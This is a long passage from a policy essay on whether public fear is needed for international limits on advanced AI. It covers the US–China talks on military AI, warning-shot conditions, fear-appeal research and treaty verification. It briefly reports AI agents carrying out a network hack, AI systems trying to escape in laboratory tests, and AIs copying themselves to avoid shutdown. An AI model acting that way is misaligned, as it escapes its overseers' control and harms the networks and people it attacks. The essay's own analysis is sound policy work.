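Negotiators finished the convention in May 2024, two years before the alarm of 2026. Some of the talks overlapped with the public debate that followed ChatGPT, so the convention is an imperfect example of a treaty made without public concern. Still, it is the only binding agreement on the list, and states reached it while the public was paying less attention. The three agreements that followed the Hugging Face hack are not binding.

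Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September, so it is not an agreement between states. Pointer describes it as voluntary and says it calls for internal and external reviews. A company could ignore it without breaking any law, and it does not cover developers in China.

Four days earlier, after talks between Trump and Xi, the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents (Axios). The channel resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on after the Cuban missile crisis. It could help prevent a misunderstanding if an AI agent from one country attacked a network in the other, but neither government has promised to stop building such agents.

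On 19 November Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on the military use of AI, which American officials now call "super intelligence" or "SI". Bessent said that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). The second statement is narrower than the first because it covers only major actions, and he did not define "major".

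VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's state news agency, Xinhua, which reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control". In 2024, by contrast, both governments put in writing that Xi and President Biden had agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

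Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the new understanding will work. Compliance would be very difficult to verify because satellites cannot show whether a person or a program approved a strike. An inspector would need access to the software that commands a rival's forces, and Coe and Vaynman would expect both sides to refuse that kind of access.

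The American and Chinese militaries are also moving to use more AI. On 30 September the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its opponents. He expects AI errors to keep killing people until a catastrophic one forces governments to reconsider, though he would rather they worked out the dangerous scenarios beforehand.

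### Why Washington and Beijing keep going

The Trump administration's main stated reason for not slowing down is competition with China. Trump told reporters after the November meeting that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent said that the United States was ahead and had to stay ahead, and that he saw no conflict between the race and the understanding on military decisions. He also argued that attacks using AI come from Chinese models, so the best defence is for American companies to remain at the frontier. The Hugging Face hack weakens this argument, because OpenAI's agents carried it out.

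Trump has given economic and political reasons too. He told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not to any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. At the summit in Shenzhen, he opposed any "globalist regulation" that might control or stifle AI. He called the technology almost completely good, but said it had some bad elements and needed watching.

Most Americans do not share Trump's priorities. In the Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite. But almost half of Trump's voters told Public First that the United States should not fall behind, even if that meant taking risks. As with the INF Treaty, the president can therefore go against national opinion without losing much support among his own voters.

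China's government tends to describe AI development as a right rather than a race. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and it opposes using technological monopolies and sanctions to hold others back. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China, and Bessent said in November that it would continue to. China's government could therefore see a proposal to freeze AI at its present level as a way to preserve an American lead. Soviet leaders objected to the Baruch Plan for the same reason.

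Trump says he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and Xi's words in the Xinhua report are consistent with that. Neither has publicly offered to restrain his own country's developers if the other does the same.

European leaders are also torn. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, joined the calls for a pause and invited the leading AI companies to discuss how the EU could help. But the EU had spent most of the previous year trying to catch up with the United States and China, and was preparing to invest billions in computing power. It has hardly any leading AI developers of its own to restrain, apart from the French company Mistral.

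### How long other agreements took

By late November 2026, a little over four months after the hack, Americans and Europeans were widely worried about AI, but no government had accepted a binding limit on its development. This is not strong evidence against the claim that fear is sufficient, because treaties normally take longer than a few months. Governments took nine years to get from the Castle Bravo test to the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and 13 from the first warning about CFCs to the Montreal Protocol. Four months after Hiroshima, Baruch had not yet presented his plan. Only the Chernobyl conventions came about as quickly as some people now hope an AI treaty will, and they required governments to share information but did not restrict any reactor.

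The incident channel fits that pattern, since it also concerns communication and appeared within ten weeks of the hack. The timing does not prove that the hack caused it, because the US and China had discussed AI risks before and had other business to settle in September. Unlike the Chernobyl conventions, the channel creates no legal duty.

Public concern could weaken before negotiations on a limit begin, as Chilson expects, or it could last at a lower level, as worry about terrorism did for more than a decade after 2001. People inside the industry were still issuing warnings in November. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on the 22nd that it was hard to imagine people controlling an AI a thousand times more capable than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared his essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence without waiting for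 2027.

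## What does this record imply for people who want limits on advanced AI?

The public is worried about AI, but no government has offered a binding limit on it. People who want one can wait for a disaster, try to frighten the public, persuade leaders and experts directly, or prepare treaty texts and ways of checking compliance. These strategies compete for the same money and staff, and some can undermine others.

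### Waiting for a warning shot

Advocates of a halt to frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, have proposed eight conditions that a warning shot would have to meet. It must be sufficiently likely, and it must come early enough for governments to act on it. It must be visceral, and it must be sudden, because people get used to harm that builds up slowly. It must be unexpected, since an event people already expected gives them no reason to change their minds. People must attribute it to AI, and it must produce a backlash against AI development rather than enthusiasm for it. Finally, a suitable response must be available, with people well placed to promote it.

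A pandemic could be an enormous disaster and still fail these tests. Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI system to help design a virus and releases it in a large city. The outbreak would be visceral, sudden and, to most people, unexpected. But to link the outbreak to AI, scientists would have to show that people had made the virus and that AI had helped them, and the virus itself might contain no sign of either. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from and where the 1918 influenza began.

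The best evidence would be the group's conversations with the AI, if the developer had kept them. Some companies may store old conversations only if their filters flag them as dangerous, and filters that failed to stop the group might also have failed to flag its conversations. The group could have split its questions between several accounts, or run a freely available model on its own computers and left no company records. A company that found the conversations would have a motive to hide them.

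Even proof that AI had helped terrorists cause an outbreak might not turn people against AI, because doctors and drug companies would be using it to fight the disease. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that calls for a halt to advanced AI development, suggests how AI companies could respond. They could say that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorists had tricked the AI into helping, the companies could say that a smarter one would have seen through the trick.

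The Hugging Face hack did better on some of these conditions and worse on others.

| Condition | Pandemic made with AI's help | Hugging Face hack |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible | Happened |
| Timely | Doubtful, because the crisis would occupy governments | Apparently |
| Visceral | Yes | No, because daily life went on |
| Sudden | Yes | Yes |
| Unexpected | Yes | Partly, because AI systems had tried to escape in laboratory tests |
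| Attributed to AI | Doubtful | Yes, because OpenAI admitted it |
| Backlash | Doubtful | Some, including calls for slower development |
| Response available | Vaccines and monitoring, but no agreed limit on AI | An incident channel, but no agreed limit on AI |

Disruption to ordinary life seems to impress people more than an incident's technical seriousness. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security world. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and never reached the pipeline's controls. The company still stopped pumping, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House stepped in.

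If an event had an 80% chance of meeting each of the eight conditions, and the chances were independent, it would meet all eight only about 17% of the time (0.8^8 ≈ 0.17). The real figure could be higher because the conditions overlap in practice. A sudden event is also more likely to be visceral, for example. There may also be more than one event, and five independent events with a 17% chance each would give about a 60% chance that at least one meets all eight. But each accident makes the next less surprising, so people may get used to AI accidents.

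Even if a warning shot prompts governments to act, they could limit the wrong thing. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a hostile superintelligence would leave nobody alive to learn from it, so a disaster that people survive will almost certainly involve a weaker AI. Governments might then restrict only what the weaker AI had done. As an example of a mismatched response, the book's website cites the American overthrow of Iraq's government after the attacks of 11 September 2001, though Iraq had little to do with them. Some officials had already wanted to overthrow that government, and the attacks gave them the chance. A minor AI disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, but only if people in several governments were ready to propose one.

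Sceptics may also accept that a disaster happened without changing their minds much about the larger danger. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, and his colleagues asked people who disagreed about AI what would change their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe. The sceptics started at about 0.1%. They said they would raise this to 1% if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but only to 0.25% if a series of AI disasters killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. They may have expected governments to respond to such disasters and so reduce the remaining danger. If so, a small change in their estimates would not mean they opposed new limits.

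### The objection to hoping for harm

Some campaigners object to hoping for a warning shot because they want to prevent disasters. One asks how experts would explain to the public that they had known of the danger but let some people die because they thought nobody would understand it otherwise.

Someone who judges only by results could answer that a disaster killing thousands would be worth it if it prevented human extinction. But the disaster would have to lead to an effective limit, and most of the disasters in this record did not. Even COVID-19 did not lead to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that few researchers do this work, so a ban would have caused little disruption.

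Campaigners who hope for a disaster because they expect it to persuade everyone may put less effort into explaining the danger beforehand. If a disaster then happens, people who have never heard the explanation are less likely to understand what it means. Campaigners can plan for a crisis without wanting one, as hospitals do.

### Frightening people on purpose

Campaigners could also try to raise fear without a disaster. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied fear appeals, which are messages meant to persuade people by frightening them. A typical one describes a disease, stresses the reader's risk and recommends an action such as getting vaccinated.

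Kim Witte and Mike Allen combined the results of more than 100 articles in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000). They measured the effect of making a message more frightening as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome | Correlation with a stronger fear appeal |
|---|---|
| Attitudes the message recommended | 0.14 |
| Intentions to act | 0.11 |
| Behaviour | 0.15 |
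| Defensive reactions | 0.20 |

The stronger messages moved people in the intended direction, but they had a slightly larger effect on defensive reactions, such as denying the danger, refusing to think about it and resenting the attempt to persuade.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, so the average person who saw one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.14, very close to Witte and Allen's results. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, but their results are averages, so some people could still have become defensive.

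Both reviews found that a believable remedy helps persuade people. In Witte's theory, people who feel threatened try to control the danger if they think the recommended action would work and that they could do it. Otherwise they try to control their fear, for example by deciding that the danger isn't real. Stressing that the remedy worked, or that people could carry it out, had its own effect on persuasion, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.18. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals without such reassurance still worked, but less well. Fear appeals also worked better when they asked people to do something once, such as getting an injection, than when they asked for a lasting change of habit.

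These results may not carry over to a campaign for an AI treaty. Most of the research is about health, where people can protect themselves by doing what the message says. Citizens cannot ratify a treaty themselves, and they may doubt that China would keep one. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured whether anyone felt afraid, so the research is better evidence about frightening messages than about fear. Behaviour is also harder to change than opinion. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. But only one study in the review measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that adding a fear appeal made no difference.

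Some researchers would rather avoid fear. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies, with 21,656 participants, in which messages about the benefits of preventing disease persuaded people more than messages about the losses from not preventing it. This is slightly different from comparing messages that frighten people with messages that don't, because describing a loss doesn't always frighten people.

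Experiments on AI warnings are more directly relevant. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about immediate harms such as misinformation. Participants remained much more worried about the immediate harms. The results suggest that warnings of extinction need not distract people from present problems. They don't show that the extra concern lasts or leads anyone to press for a treaty.

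In a more useful test, researchers would show one group a warning about AI and another group the same warning with a treaty proposal that explained how to verify China's compliance. A month later, they would find out how many people in each group had contacted a legislator. The health research suggests that the second group would do more, because its members would have a believable remedy and a single thing to do. If so, research on verification would help persuade voters as well as diplomats.

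### What a frightened public might support instead

Fear could also strengthen support for racing ahead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four possible responses to advanced AI. One is an American national project, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and tries to control its development everywhere. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour a halt, rate the risks of war and of losing control of the AI as high under this project. Yet a voter who hears that AI could give its owner power over the world may reasonably conclude that America must get it first. In 1939, scientists urged Roosevelt to look into an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one.

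More Americans worry about humans misusing AI than about AI agents acting on their own. A general increase in fear might therefore lead people to demand penalties for misuse rather than limits on how capable a system companies may build.

Comparing AI to nuclear war may add to the problem. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, argues that the comparison encourages the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous parts of the arms race. The paper instead compares AI to nuclear winter, the uncertain chain of effects on climate and food that could follow a nuclear war, because AI is already disrupting societies through disinformation and distrust. The nuclear winter comparison suits gradual harms, but it could mislead people about a sudden loss of control over AI.

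Campaigners can lose credibility even when their warnings are accurate. Suppose the true chance that AI causes a catastrophe within ten years is 10%. Someone who correctly says so will look wrong nine times out of ten, although a 10% chance of extinction would justify a great deal of caution. Naming a year is even riskier. If 2027 and 2028 pass without a disaster, many people will remember Coxon's warning as a failed prediction, although he said only that the danger could rise sharply by then. Campaigners can partly protect themselves by giving probabilities and saying in advance what evidence would make them less worried.

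### Persuading leaders directly

Some campaigners think governments can agree to limit AI without a disaster to warn them first. Politicians could wait for a reactor accident or an oil spill before acting, since their own lives were not clearly at stake. An AI that killed everyone would kill them too, so a leader who understood this would treat it as seriously as a possible war. These campaigners therefore think the main obstacle is that leaders are not paying attention or do not understand the situation, which campaigners can change without anyone dying.

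Cold War history partly supports this, since leaders' own fear of nuclear war seems to have helped produce treaties. But those who make this argument also note that governments recognised the power of the atomic bomb before anyone had exploded one. Those governments tried to build it. A leader who fears advanced AI may also try to build it unless a treaty looks safer.

Different leaders may find different evidence convincing. An AI that tries to copy itself to another machine may alarm a computer scientist, while a security official may see a fault that the company has already fixed. The official might care more about an AI that broke into a power grid. Barnett and Scher want researchers to find out what convinces particular decision-makers, and to build harmless demonstrations of dangerous abilities. A demonstration would be easier to attribute to AI than a pandemic would be. A sceptic could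 still dismiss it as artificial, so it would be more convincing if officials from rival countries could choose the tests.

Leaders who already want limits on AI may still think a treaty is impossible. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a discussion at that year's World Economic Forum in which the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favoured a slower pace but doubted that countries could agree on one. More frightening evidence would not address that doubt. Finke suggests surveying American and Chinese experts about the main risks and how to remedy them, and expects dialogue between the two groups to speed up agreement.

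Another weakness of relying on leaders is that they leave office. A new president can drop a predecessor's promise, and a treaty still has to get through the US Senate. Private persuasion can start a negotiation, but someone will probably have to win over the public and legislators before it ends.

### Borrowing from nuclear history

Campaigners often support their proposals by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. In her review of works that do this, Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It gives people a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry and deterrence, and examples of what not to do. One example, from a work she reviews, is that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its tight security. A company that puts off safety research until just before it builds a dangerous AI may therefore have little time for it, because rivals could be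 close behind. The comparison also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered something as ambitious as the Baruch Plan.

The Baruch Plan failed even after Hiroshima, so an equally shocking AI disaster might still leave the main disagreements in place. Several works in the review nevertheless contrast the lack of agreement about AI risk with a unified response to Hiroshima. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) also describe nuclear governance as a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and hope that AI governance will not need a similar catastrophe.

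Klyman and Piliero think the differences between nuclear technology and AI matter more than the similarities. A power station can run on fuel that is unsuitable for bombs, whereas an AI that helps chemists find medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Anyone can copy an AI model once its developer releases it. Companies built 51 notable models in 2023, and governments built two. Klyman and Piliero therefore want states to focus on limiting how they use AI. Their precedents include a US–Soviet agreement on dangerous manoeuvres at sea and a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal companies' secrets by hacking. Similar rules could prevent some misuse, but they would not help much if the danger comes from building a system nobody can control.

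Finke uses the nuclear comparison differently, to work out what an AI treaty might say. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computing power used to train an AI, and asks when they should raise the cap. He also assumes that these governments fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. His reasons are that leading AI figures in both the United States and China signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war, and that a government willing to negotiate such a treaty would probably share their view.

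The first reason is about scientists and executives rather than governments. The second may well be true, but it doesn't explain how governments would become that afraid. It also leaves out other motives. A country that was falling behind might want a cap just to slow the leader.

According to Finke, strong fear of nuclear war made states accept inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they might otherwise have refused. That treaty is an awkward precedent for AI because it did not require the United States and the Soviet Union to open their own weapons programmes to inspectors. An AI treaty would need inspections in the leading countries.

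The assumption also affects the treaty's terms. Finke proposes an initial five-year period, during which a new organisation would draw up the conditions for raising the cap. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, so members could respond if an outside country started building one.

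By Finke's reasoning, governments that feared AI less would care more about their freedom to act, and would probably want easier ways to withdraw. Fear could also fade before the five years were up. Members would then have to renew the cap when voters had stopped worrying and companies were eager to resume.

### Preparing before governments are ready

Barnett and Scher recommend building the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work worldwide, which they call an Off Switch. Governments could build it without agreeing now to ever use it. Someone who doubts that AI could cause extinction might still want the option, for example to stop terrorists from using an AI that turned out to be dangerous.

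Someone must have authority to order a stop, and governments must be able to prevent others from seizing that authority. A false alarm would be expensive, so Barnett and Scher suggest several levels of response, from a short pause in some activities to a halt lasting decades. They also want plans for shutting down an AI that has copied itself onto other computers, and they ask which preparations would take years and which could wait for an emergency.

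Verification has to start early because the easiest method, counting chips, may not last. Training a frontier AI takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make and which are hard to hide in large numbers. But developers keep finding ways to train a given AI with fewer chips, and more countries may learn to make their own. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that verifying limits on AI could become no harder than the nuclear verification that states have already managed, provided that inspectors concentrate on chips and researchers develop the methods in advance. Other works in the review add that chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and that counting chips does not stop the spread of an AI already trained.

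History offers some support for preparing early. Existing guidelines sped up the Chernobyl conventions, but a draft inspection protocol for biological weapons was still not adopted after the anthrax letters. A draft saves time only once governments want an agreement, and Barnett and Scher call winning over decision-makers the hardest part of building an Off Switch.

### Choosing without knowing whether fear is necessary

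Whether or not treaties need public fear, governments would need a proposal and a way to verify it, so preparing both is worth funding. If fear is necessary, both would have to be ready before it faded, but waiting for a disaster would still be a poor plan because people can become frightened without one. If fear is unnecessary, leaders could reach agreement sooner. Contact between American and Chinese experts is also worth funding, because their governments will need people who understand the other side's concerns.

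Explaining the danger accurately and asking people to support a specific limit is safer than using fear. Trying to frighten people helps most if fear is necessary for an agreement, and it could increase support for an AI race or damage campaigners' credibility. Public support could matter even if leaders negotiated a treaty without public pressure, because the treaty might still depend on a few senators who wanted to know what their voters thought.

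The most useful preparation would make a treaty more attractive to governments that are not especially afraid. Examples include developing ways to count and monitor chips without exposing military or commercial secrets, and research that narrows down how capable an AI can become before people lose control of it. The threshold experiments suggest that knowing that limit more precisely could increase cooperation more than a more frightening description of the disaster would.

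Governments could also agree in advance on what to do after a serious AI incident. For example, the United States and China could promise to meet within two weeks of one to consider a draft limit their experts had already discussed. They could arrange the meeting through the incident channel they announced in September. Neither would have to restrict its companies before an incident.
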